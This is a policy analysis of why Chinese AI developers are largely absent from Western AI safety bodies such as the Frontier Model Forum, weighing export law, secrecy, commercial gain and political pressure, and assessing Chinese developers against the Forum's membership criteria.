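The Forum's members exchange secrets that have military value, and they compete for the same customers. FIRST comes closest to this combination, but many of its members are universities and government teams that do not sell competing products. It also deals mostly with software weaknesses, which a company can usually patch. A jailbreak may keep working in modified forms after a developer tries to block it, so the Forum's members would have to trust a newcomer for longer.

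WANO's members also keep their reviews secret, but a leaked review would be less dangerous than a leaked jailbreak, which is a few lines of text that anyone with access to the model can try. If a review criticised a plant for poor training, a competitor could leak it to embarrass the operator but could not use it to damage the reactor from another country.

Nuclear operators also have less to gain from each other's failures. Most sell electricity in their own country, so CNNC does not win customers when an American plant shuts down. AI companies sell worldwide, and a developer that knew about a rival's safety problems could use them in its marketing or to improve its own products. But the DNA companies and the members of 3GPP compete just as directly, which suggests that rivals can cooperate if they don't have to reveal much.

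Military use is a harder problem. Nuclear technology has military uses, but WANO's reviewers can examine how staff run a power station without discussing weapons. The Forum can't separate safety from military matters as easily, because the dangerous capabilities its members discuss are what a hostile military or intelligence service would want to know about. Huawei's place in 3GPP also worried American officials, who feared Chinese espionage through phone networks, but they could tolerate it partly because 3GPP publishes the standard.

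The biggest uncertainty is whether AI companies would suffer from each other's accidents as nuclear operators do. American nuclear operators even share some of the legal liability, because the Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if the damage from an accident at one American plant exceeds its owner's insurance. Chinese operators are not part of that scheme, so the risk they share with American operators is losing public and political support after an accident.

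AI developers have no comparable scheme for sharing liability. Governments everywhere might respond to a disaster involving a Chinese model by restricting all AI, in which case American companies would have good reason to help prevent such a disaster. Or they might ban only Chinese models, which would bring American companies more business. Companies that expect the second reaction have much less reason to share safety information than nuclear operators had after Chernobyl.

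A WANO-style review could still work for parts of AI safety that involve few secrets. A team from several companies could examine how a developer handles incident reports, or whether its staff can delay a release when a safety test goes badly. The reviewers would not need to see model weights or working jailbreaks. A review of how a company protects its weights would be much harder to arrange with a foreign competitor, because the report would reveal the weakest points in that protection to a potential thief.

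## Why AI safety bodies with both Western and Chinese members are rare

No single reason explains why so few AI safety bodies have both Western and Chinese members. Secrecy best explains why Chinese developers are missing from the Frontier Model Forum. But most of the other safety bodies they haven't joined publish their work, so a lack of commercial gain is the more likely reason there. US export law has pushed Chinese companies out of some confidential exchanges without banning membership. Political pressure has grown since 2025, but several Chinese companies have joined American-led AI foundations in that time.

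### Five explanations and what they predict

1. US law forbids it. American companies may not legally do what shared membership involves. Companies on the Entity List should then be missing from every body with American members, and unlisted Chinese companies should join about as often as other foreign ones.
2. The material is too sensitive. Members would be giving a Chinese company information that could hurt them if it leaked. Chinese companies should then be common in bodies that publish their work and missing from those that keep it secret.
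3. Chinese companies gain too little. Membership costs more in fees and staff time than it is worth to them. They should join bodies that help them sell products and avoid or leave the rest, as non-Chinese companies in the same position would.
4. The political and reputational cost deters both sides. Each expects criticism or punishment from a government. Chinese memberships should then fall after a blacklisting or a campaign in Congress.
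5. Chinese companies have bodies of their own. They can do the same work at home, so the companies most active in Chinese bodies should be the least active in Western ones.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the law forbids membership, but even several might not refute the weaker claim that the law makes membership less likely.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the AI bodies and the comparisons from other industries. Its ratings of commercial gain are rough judgements of how much a Chinese member could expect to benefit. They depend on whether companies sell something that needs the body's output. If they depended on whether companies joined, the third explanation could never be proved wrong.

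| Body | What members share | Commercial gain | Chinese members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Opinions and research, mostly published | Low | Baidu, 2018 to 2020 | Baidu left |
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential warnings | Moderate | None known | No shared work |
| MLCommons speed tests | Code and results, mostly published | High | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Inspur | Companies used the tests, but the largest now submit less |
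| AILuminate | Draft rules, in an open group | Low | Staff from Lenovo and Huawei's Futurewei | Contact |
| C2PA | Draft standard, later published | Moderate | TikTok (disputed) | Steering seat in 2026 |
| PyTorch Foundation | Public code | High | Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon, Ant Group | Three board seats |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Public protocols | Moderate | Huawei, Lenovo, Alibaba and others | Membership still growing |
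| Open Secure AI Alliance | Open security tools | Moderate | None known | No shared work |
| 3GPP | Draft standards, later published | High | Huawei | Huawei stayed after its listing |
| FIRST | Confidential warnings | Moderate | Huawei until 2019, Alibaba | Huawei suspended |
| WANO | Confidential plant reviews | Moderate | Four nuclear operators | Full participation |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Screening protocol | Moderate | GenScript (disputed) | Common protocol |

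### Whether US law forbids membership

Huawei is the clearest counterexample to the legal explanation. The PyTorch Foundation admitted it in 2023, more than four years after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, and Huawei also remained in 3GPP.

The prediction about unlisted companies also fails. Alibaba and Tencent are not known to be on the Entity List, but neither has a known role in the Forum or in writing AILuminate. Baidu was not on the list when it left the Partnership.

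Export law better explains why companies lose their place in bodies they had already joined. FIRST cited changes to the export rules when it suspended Huawei, and Inspur's server business has had no known MLCommons results since it was also added to the US Entity List.

A weaker but more believable claim than the first explanation is that a listing can discourage contact that remains legal. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that does some safety work, on the Entity List. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact. But the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and the article predicts a "chilling effect".

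### Whether the material is too sensitive

Two facts fit the second explanation. Chinese companies have their largest roles in bodies that publish most of what their members produce, such as the PyTorch Foundation and 3GPP. The Forum, which depends on confidential information, has no known Chinese member.

WANO, the nuclear association, keeps its reviews confidential, yet one of its members is China National Nuclear Corporation. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes that company as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. FIRST also had Chinese members for years before it suspended Huawei. Companies can therefore share confidential material with Chinese members, at least when a leak would do limited damage or when an accident would hurt everyone.

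Secrecy explains only one of the Chinese companies' absences from AI safety bodies. The Partnership publishes most of its work, AILuminate's working group accepts non-members, and the Open Secure AI Alliance exists to release open tools. A Chinese developer could take part in all three without seeing a rival's unpublished jailbreaks. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have no known role in any of them.

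For the Forum, the argument from secrecy became stronger in 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee recommended sharing threat information and penalizing "illicit extraction". According to MeriTalk, an earlier congressional inquiry was to examine models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

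If the Forum's members accept the report's conclusion, they would see some of the most likely Chinese applicants as the companies they have warned about. The conclusion does not, however, prove that any particular company copied a model.

### Whether Chinese companies gain too little

Commercial gain explains more of the table than any other factor. Chinese companies took substantial roles in all three bodies rated high for commercial gain. For example, Cambricon needs PyTorch to run well on its chips, and *Cambricon takes a PyTorch Foundation board seat* (Hsiao, 2026) links the company's new seats to a wider turn towards software among Chinese chip companies. In the two bodies rated low, Baidu left and the big model developers mostly stayed away.

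The same reasoning applies to companies from other countries, several of which left the Partnership at about the same time as Baidu.

Gain explains less about Chinese membership in the seven bodies with a moderate rating. Five of them have had Chinese members, counting the disputed cases of TikTok and GenScript. The Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance have no known Chinese members, so some other factor must separate them from the other five.

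The Forum is the hardest case for this explanation because it gives members early warning of attacks that might work on their own models, which they can't get from its publications. A Chinese developer would find these warnings useful, but might still decide that they didn't justify the Forum's fees and conditions.

Chinese developers may also have more to gain from joining a safety body than they once did. The House Homeland Security Committee's report found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent* (Huang, 2026) lists DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb among the companies that have adopted Chinese models. A developer with Western business customers has more reason to want a respected safety grade than one that sells only in China.

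If Chinese developers stay out of safety bodies mainly because they have little to gain, they should start to join as this business grows. There is no clear sign of that yet. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, customers choose the models for their cost, performance and ease of customisation. As long as buyers don't ask for evidence of safety, membership will do little to increase sales.

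### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies". Tencent had been on it since 2025 and was seeking removal, according to Fortune (2026). Section 1260H of a defence law requires the list, which is separate from the Entity List and covers companies that operate in the United States. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, counted 188 entities on it.

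The two companies had some warning, because the Pentagon had announced a new version of the list on 13 February and then withdrawn it. DLA Piper (2026) found the June version almost identical to the withdrawn one.

The Pentagon gave the same two grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu. It described each as indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. It also called each a contributor to China's defence industry because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its notice does not describe any military product or contract.

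Both companies reject the listing. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless" and said it would use every available option to get off the list, according to AFP's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military* (2026). Alibaba sued in June, arguing that it has no relationship with the commission. Its petition also said that the ministry is a regulator, not an affiliate, and that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's regulations.

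On 26 October, a federal judge sided with Alibaba and temporarily blocked a related rule on lobbying. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported that Alibaba remains on the list while its main case continues. Courts also ruled on two other companies' cases in August. One blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, and another ordered the case of DJI, the drone maker, to be reconsidered.

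The list does not stop an American company from sitting on a board with Alibaba. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, set out its main effects, using the Pentagon's current official name:

- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy directly from listed companies. From 30 June 2027 the ban extends to goods and services that include theirs.
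- Since January 2026 Pentagon contractors may not use listed companies' AI products to carry out their contracts, unless they have a waiver.
- The Pentagon may not award contracts to a company that shares a lobbying firm with a listed company. This is the rule that the judge blocked in Alibaba's case.
- A listing is a red flag under export law. Before giving a listed company any controlled item, a supplier should check whether it counts as a military end user.

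If the Forum admitted Alibaba or Baidu, its members would have to consider export law before sending some technical warnings. The 2027 ban might also affect open-source foundations. Kobes and colleagues noted that the rules did not yet specify how far down the supply chain the ban would reach. Alibaba's engineers write code that ends up in many other companies' products, but it is uncertain whether free code would count.

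### What happened to Alibaba's American partners

The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Alibaba had lost five American lobbying firms and Tencent four by the end of June 2026. A source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba had itself fired dozens of lobbyists, so it is unclear who ended some of these relationships.

The open-source foundations, by contrast, welcomed Alibaba after the listing. The Agentic AI Foundation admitted Alibaba Group in August. In September the Linux Foundation introduced Alibaba Cloud as a new member of the PyTorch Foundation. It also published a statement by Mark Collier, the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, that Alibaba Cloud and the other Chinese members strengthened the "global open source AI ecosystem".

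The most likely reason for the difference is that the firms' other clients could lose Pentagon contracts under the lobbying rule, while no similar rule applied to the foundations. If the label alone drove partners away, the foundations would be expected to hesitate too. The political explanation is therefore more convincing when a government attaches a specific penalty to the relationship.

An industry body that lobbied for its members might worry about the same rule. The Department of War's *Section 851 Implementation* describes lobbying firms that represent both a Pentagon contractor and a listed company, but does not mention industry associations. Even if the rule covers such associations, it would probably have little effect on the Forum, which has a policy against lobbying.

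Alibaba told the court that it was losing backers in the United States. This may be true, but Alibaba had a reason to emphasise the damage because it wanted the court's help.

### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress have criticised Western bodies for their Chinese members, mainly over open-source software and technical standards.

In June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the Eclipse Foundation in Brussels about its work with a Chinese counterpart on OpenHarmony, an operating system based largely on Huawei's code. The committee asked whether anyone had commissioned an independent audit for back doors, and how the Foundation would keep Chinese intelligence law from shaping the software.

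In a September 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) questioned Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei. The letter described a "pattern of institutional influence" and noted that Huawei and Futurewei hold separate memberships across Linux Foundation groups, including LF AI & Data. Futurewei staff have also worked in the AILuminate group, so the same complaint could apply to one of the few known Chinese contributions to a Western safety benchmark.

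Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, named the PyTorch Foundation in a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (Warner, 2025). He accepted that Chinese participation in open-source communities might be unavoidable, but objected to giving Chinese companies a role in governance. He asked the bureau to consider applying its "deemed export" powers to projects that companies on the Entity List help govern. These powers treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

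The PyTorch Foundation still added Chinese board members after Warner's letter. Huawei had the only Chinese seat when he wrote it, and Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each had one a year later.

An earlier campaign over RISC-V, a free design for the basic instructions that chips follow, had also achieved little by then. The Standard reported that Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with any Chinese organisation on RISC-V. Warner wrote in his letter that Chinese companies made up nearly half of the board of RISC-V's governing body. He was also concerned that the body had moved to Switzerland. If Congress pushed harder, other foundations might also move abroad instead of expelling members.

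The pressure has since spread beyond technology. In July 2026 the same committee, also known as the House Select Committee on China, asked the owner of Washington's professional basketball and hockey teams in a published letter to explain its partnership with Alibaba. Any well-known American organisation that admits a listed company can expect similar questions.

Such letters may still deter organisations that have not yet admitted a Chinese company. This effect is hard to observe, because membership lists show which companies an association has admitted but not whether it decided against inviting one such as DeepSeek. The Open Secure AI Alliance is the most plausible example of this caution, because it is asking the US government to support open models.

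There is much less evidence that membership causes political problems on the Chinese side. Baidu may have left the Partnership for this reason, but it did not say so, and Chinese companies have publicised their seats in American-led foundations.

### Whether Chinese bodies are a substitute

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is the nearest Chinese equivalent of a Western industry safety body. It has official backing. AI Frontiers describes it as part of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. In December 2024 the Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

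DeepSeek fits the fifth explanation well, since it signed the Alliance's commitments and is not known to belong to any Western safety body. The Alliance and CAICT's own safety tests let Chinese developers show their government and domestic customers that they take safety seriously.

It is unconfirmed whether any foreign company belongs to the Alliance. If one does, the Alliance has mixed membership, and Western and Chinese companies may find it easier to meet under Chinese leadership than under Western leadership. If foreign companies have stayed out, the separation is mutual.

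Huawei and Alibaba both joined CAICT's convention on AI agents in November 2026 while belonging to the Agentic AI Foundation, so companies do not always choose one side. Baidu launched its own alliance a year after its exit from the Partnership became public, which suggests that a domestic group can follow a departure rather than cause it.

A Chinese body also cannot provide everything that a Western one does. The Alliance has no authority over PyTorch's budget, and it presumably cannot tell its members which jailbreaks OpenAI has recently found.

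Doing safety work through a domestic body may make it politically harder for Chinese companies to join Western ones. The Pentagon cited affiliation with the industry ministry as a reason for listing Alibaba and Baidu, and the Alliance is part of an institute under that ministry. The Pentagon did not mention the Alliance, but a Chinese company that does its safety work there strengthens the kind of tie that American officials object to.

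Two other organisations sometimes come up as Chinese alternatives, but neither has companies as members. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It had credible claims to government support, although its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

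The World AI Cooperation Organization is a body of states. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai, and its aims include making AI development safe and fair. It is too new to explain why Chinese companies stayed out of Western bodies before that summer.

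The organisation could still make mixed membership rarer. It had 38 signatories by August, when Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reported that the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and the American camp. Companies have not faced a general demand of this kind, but governments that expect each other to choose may later expect companies to do the same.

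### Refusal and absence

A missing company may have applied and failed, declined an invitation, or never thought about joining. These possibilities have different causes, and the public evidence seldom separates them:

- The Partnership on AI admitted Baidu and said it wanted more Chinese members. It is not known to have turned a Chinese company away.
- The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement invited other developers without excluding any country. Whether a Chinese company applied, or the Forum approached one, is not public.
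- MLCommons admitted several Chinese companies and limits what listed ones may do. Its safety group was open to the rest.
- C2PA admitted TikTok and later gave it a senior seat.
- The PyTorch and Agentic AI foundations have admitted Chinese companies repeatedly, with no known refusal.
- Whether the Open Secure AI Alliance invited or rejected any Chinese company is not public.

The best-documented exclusions all involve Huawei and bodies outside AI. FIRST suspended the company, TF-CSIRT declined to accredit its security team, and the SD Association and IEEE briefly restricted it. No AI safety body has publicly refused a Chinese applicant.

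Companies can also be missing without anyone having decided to exclude them. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed an open letter from Stanford about AI's economic effects, and none was from China. Huang blamed poor information about Chinese AI, writing that "no one intended the omission". The signatories were individuals, not companies, and Huang was giving an opinion about the organisers' motives. But a safety body that recruits through its founders' contacts could easily end up with no Chinese members in the same way.

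Even a complete record of applications would miss some refusals, because a company that expects rejection may never apply, and an executive may learn privately that an application would be unwelcome. The Forum could remove some of the doubt by publishing how many applications it has received and from which countries, without naming the companies.

### What twelve cases can show

Twelve cases are enough to reject the strict versions of several explanations. Huawei's board seat shows that US law does not forbid all shared membership, and WANO shows that confidentiality does not always keep Chinese companies out.

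The twelve cases are too few to measure how much each of the five explanations matters. If each explanation either applies to a body or does not, there are 32 possible combinations, and twelve cases can cover fewer than half of them. The cases also overlap. Huawei or its subsidiary appears in six of them, and the PyTorch and Agentic AI foundations both belong to the Linux Foundation, so one organisation's policy may account for two results.

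The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the Forum. It is the only AI body in the table built around exchanging secrets, but it is also a small group of rival American companies, and it works on detecting Chinese copying of their models. Any of these features could keep Chinese developers out, and there is no similar AI body without them to compare it with.

Researchers could learn more from a change that affects only one of the causes. If a court took Alibaba off the Pentagon's list and the company then joined a safety body, political risk would look more important as a cause. The Forum could also open a separate research group that handled no confidential material. If Chinese developers applied, secrecy would probably have been the main barrier, and if they didn't, they probably saw too little to gain.

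## Whether Chinese developers meet the Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum publishes its admission criteria, so outsiders can estimate how an application from a Chinese developer would fare. Several Chinese developers probably have advanced enough models. Their clearest weakness is that none is known to have published its own guidelines for handling severe risks, which the Forum requires. But falling short is not specific to Chinese developers, since xAI and Mistral, two Western companies outside the Forum, also seem to miss at least one criterion.

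### What the Forum asks of applicants

The Frontier Model Forum's criteria cover capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. An applicant must:

- give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and to society
- publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
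- give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release
- give evidence that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society
- commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding it for at least three years.

The Forum's criteria do not include nationality, export controls or ties to a government. The Forum says only that it "seeks" members that meet the criteria, which seems to leave it free to turn down a company that meets them all.

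The Forum requires companies to publish only the acknowledgement and the guidelines. A company could show the Forum its other evidence in private, so outsiders can often tell that an applicant would fail on guidelines but seldom whether it would fail on internal reviews.

Some of the terms in the Forum's criteria are also loose. "Guidelines" could mean a full safety framework, with tests and danger thresholds, or a few pages of principles. A review process qualifies if it "may" delay a release, even if it has never delayed one. "Support" for outside research could mean funding it or just giving researchers access to a model.

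For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance tests or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in June 2026 would have to outperform the models already in wide use in June 2025, but not newer ones. A developer's model can therefore be many months behind the leading models and still count as frontier.

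### Whether their models are advanced enough

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, has the strongest evidence. In February 2026 it released GLM-5, which it said closely matched Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026). Anthropic had launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so if Z.ai's comparison is right, GLM-5 was comfortably ahead of year-old models, at least in programming.

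CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested a later version, GLM-5.2, and concluded that it was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026 (CAISI, 2026). The Forum's definition also covers closed models, so this finding doesn't settle whether Z.ai qualifies, but with a 12-month allowance it very likely does. Z.ai also has resources, with a market value of $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, according to CAISI's full report on the model (CAISI, 2026).

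Alibaba and DeepSeek probably qualify too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, chose companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026. It included Alibaba Cloud and made an exception to keep DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released its V4 model afterwards. A company outside the top ten can still meet the Forum's definition, which requires only that its model outperform those of a year ago.

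Moonshot AI, an Alibaba-backed start-up, is a useful fourth case because much less is known about its safety work. In January 2025, Moonshot and DeepSeek both released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). OpenAI's model was only months old, so both companies had probably met the Forum's definition by then. The criterion concerns proven ability, and these releases are good evidence of it, although they are almost two years old.

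### What they have said about the risks

Z.ai has done the most to acknowledge the risks. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed it, but none of those companies' leaders did. Z.ai has said little about extreme risks in its corporate announcements, so the Forum would have to accept its chief executive's signature as the company's acknowledgement, which seems reasonable.

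DeepSeek is harder to judge. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, expressed pessimism about AI's overall effect on society at a state-backed conference. The company's founder rarely speaks in public, and the Chinese government reportedly told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. Its silence may therefore reflect the government's wishes as much as its own view of the risks. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks either. The best evidence for both companies is a safety pledge they signed in December 2024.

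### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Singer, their main purpose is to get companies to set red lines, or levels of dangerous capability that models should not cross, and to plan what to do if a model reaches one. For example, a company might decide in advance to hold back any model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it had working safeguards.

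Signatories also promised to red-team their models (attack them as a hostile user would), be open about what the models can and can't do, and build the internal structures needed to keep them safe. Most importantly for the Forum's criteria, each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would evaluate and manage severe risks.

The people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because a pledge without them would have left out one of the two most important countries for frontier AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The others' reasons are not public, and Singer cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

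Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are not known to have published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. It predates Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. Z.ai later told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published a framework "yet". The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two years after the summit, and no framework from any of the three companies has come to light since.

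Having a framework does not automatically lead to Forum membership. Of the twelve companies with frameworks on METR's list, six are members. The other six (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI) are not known to have joined.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a state-backed industry alliance had organised. They included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote several of the promises, and Singer compares the document with the Seoul text. Signatories agreed to:

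- assess the safety of models and services before making them public
- keep testing throughout a model's life, including through red-teaming and checks on whether it behaves as intended
- set up a system for handling security flaws and other risks, and fix problems promptly
- protect data and critical infrastructure
- take suitable safety measures in open-source projects
- be open about their models' capabilities and limitations
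- build internal structures to keep frontier systems secure.

Some of the Chinese document's wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired it. It adds more detailed requirements for data and infrastructure security and a specific promise on open-source work. That promise is relevant to companies such as DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models.

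The biggest difference is over red lines, which are central to the Seoul commitments but not to the Chinese ones. Chinese signatories would be expected to deal with any dangerous capability they found, but they have not promised to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and was anxious not to repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

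An update in July 2025 brought the text slightly closer to the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the update.

The commitments would probably not satisfy the Forum's requirement for published guidelines, because they are shared promises that don't explain how a company such as Alibaba tests its models or which results it would treat as a concern. They also lack fixed thresholds, but the Forum's criteria don't mention these. If DeepSeek published a clear account of its tests and safeguards without thresholds, the Forum could accept it under its existing rules.

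Chinese developers can also draw on a domestic risk management framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line could lead to limits on a model's further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. None of the four developers is known to have adopted it.

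The Chinese government's most recent AI safety guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its preface warns that AI shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. The framework also includes safety guidelines for model developers. A company could cite it in an application, but the Forum asks for the applicant's own guidelines.

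### Whether a safety review could delay a release

Chinese law gives developers a better case on this criterion than on published guidelines. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A Chinese applicant could argue that a review required by law is a stronger guarantee than an American company's voluntary one.

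The Forum's criterion refers only to "safety", so the Forum would have to decide whether China's assessment counts. It could object that the assessment covers the wrong risks, since a model could pass and still help someone plan a cyberattack. Companies have to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights, among other requirements. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, which concern content, fairness and reliability much more than weapons or loss of control.

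Outsiders can see little of the developers' own reviews. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that it had put through its final safety evaluations, but it published no details of those evaluations. It also reported that it had held an emergency drill in the past year and could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. For an open-weight model, a rollback can only affect the copies Z.ai runs itself, because it can't recall files people have already downloaded.

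According to Z.ai's technical report, GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI system can find security flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same test to assess the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai presented its score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment, but the company has at least some of the data that such an assessment would need.

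DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but did not publish the results. It could share them with the Forum privately. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

Publishing so little is normal among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including all four discussed here. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that only 31 of the models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch. Nine is very few, even though the total includes models from as early as 2021, before most companies anywhere published such results. The companies may also have run other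 tests in private.

Forum members might not find this criterion easy to meet either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. They can still delay a release, which is all the criterion requires. The published criteria do not mention rechecking existing members.

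### Support for outside testing

Z.ai told the Institute that it had not commissioned any independent testing of its flagship model before release. No public evidence shows that Alibaba or DeepSeek commissioned any for theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used outside testers, although the companies paid some of the testers and often controlled what the testers could publish.

Outside organizations test Chinese models after release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered its capabilities, security and safeguards. In November 2025 the Chinese state research institute CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

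Whether this counts as "support" depends on how the Forum sees open weights. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives researchers more freedom than one that offers access only through its own servers. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). On this view, Z.ai's release of GLM-5's weights supports every researcher who downloads them.

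A serious weakness in the argument is that testing after release comes too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Foreign testers would also lose the access they rely on if Beijing limited overseas use of China's best open models, which Popa reported it was considering. The criterion also covers independent studies of AI's effects on society, but it is unconfirmed whether any of the four companies supports them.

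### How the developers score in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public comparison of these companies. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in six areas, and the Institute averaged the grades into a score from 0 to 4.3. The table includes Meta because it had the lowest grade of the four Forum members in the index. The Institute did not grade Moonshot.

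| Company | Flagship model | Own safety framework | Outside testing before release | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark | Published | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None | None commissioned | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None known | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Published | None known | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None | None known | F (0.47) |
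| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None | None known | F (0.33) |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored closer to Meta, the lowest of the Forum members that were graded, than Meta did to Anthropic, the highest. Anthropic scored 2.66, Meta 1.32 and Z.ai 0.88. On "current harms", which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba each got C- and Meta got D-. Meta's grade was low partly because of its record on children's safety, which has little to do with frontier risks.

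All three Chinese companies got an F for assessing the risks of their models, which is closer to what the Forum does, while Meta got a D+. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both fallen from a D in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. By 2026 Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many questions were still open.

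The grades are an imperfect guide to the Forum's criteria. They also cover matters the Forum does not ask about, such as whistleblower protection. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the statement on superintelligence, which the Institute also organised. Both favour Z.ai. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, the grades depend heavily on what companies publish.

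### How xAI and Mistral compare

xAI and Mistral, Western developers with safety records similar to those of Chinese developers, both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither is known to be a member of the Forum. This suggests that nationality is not what keeps companies out.

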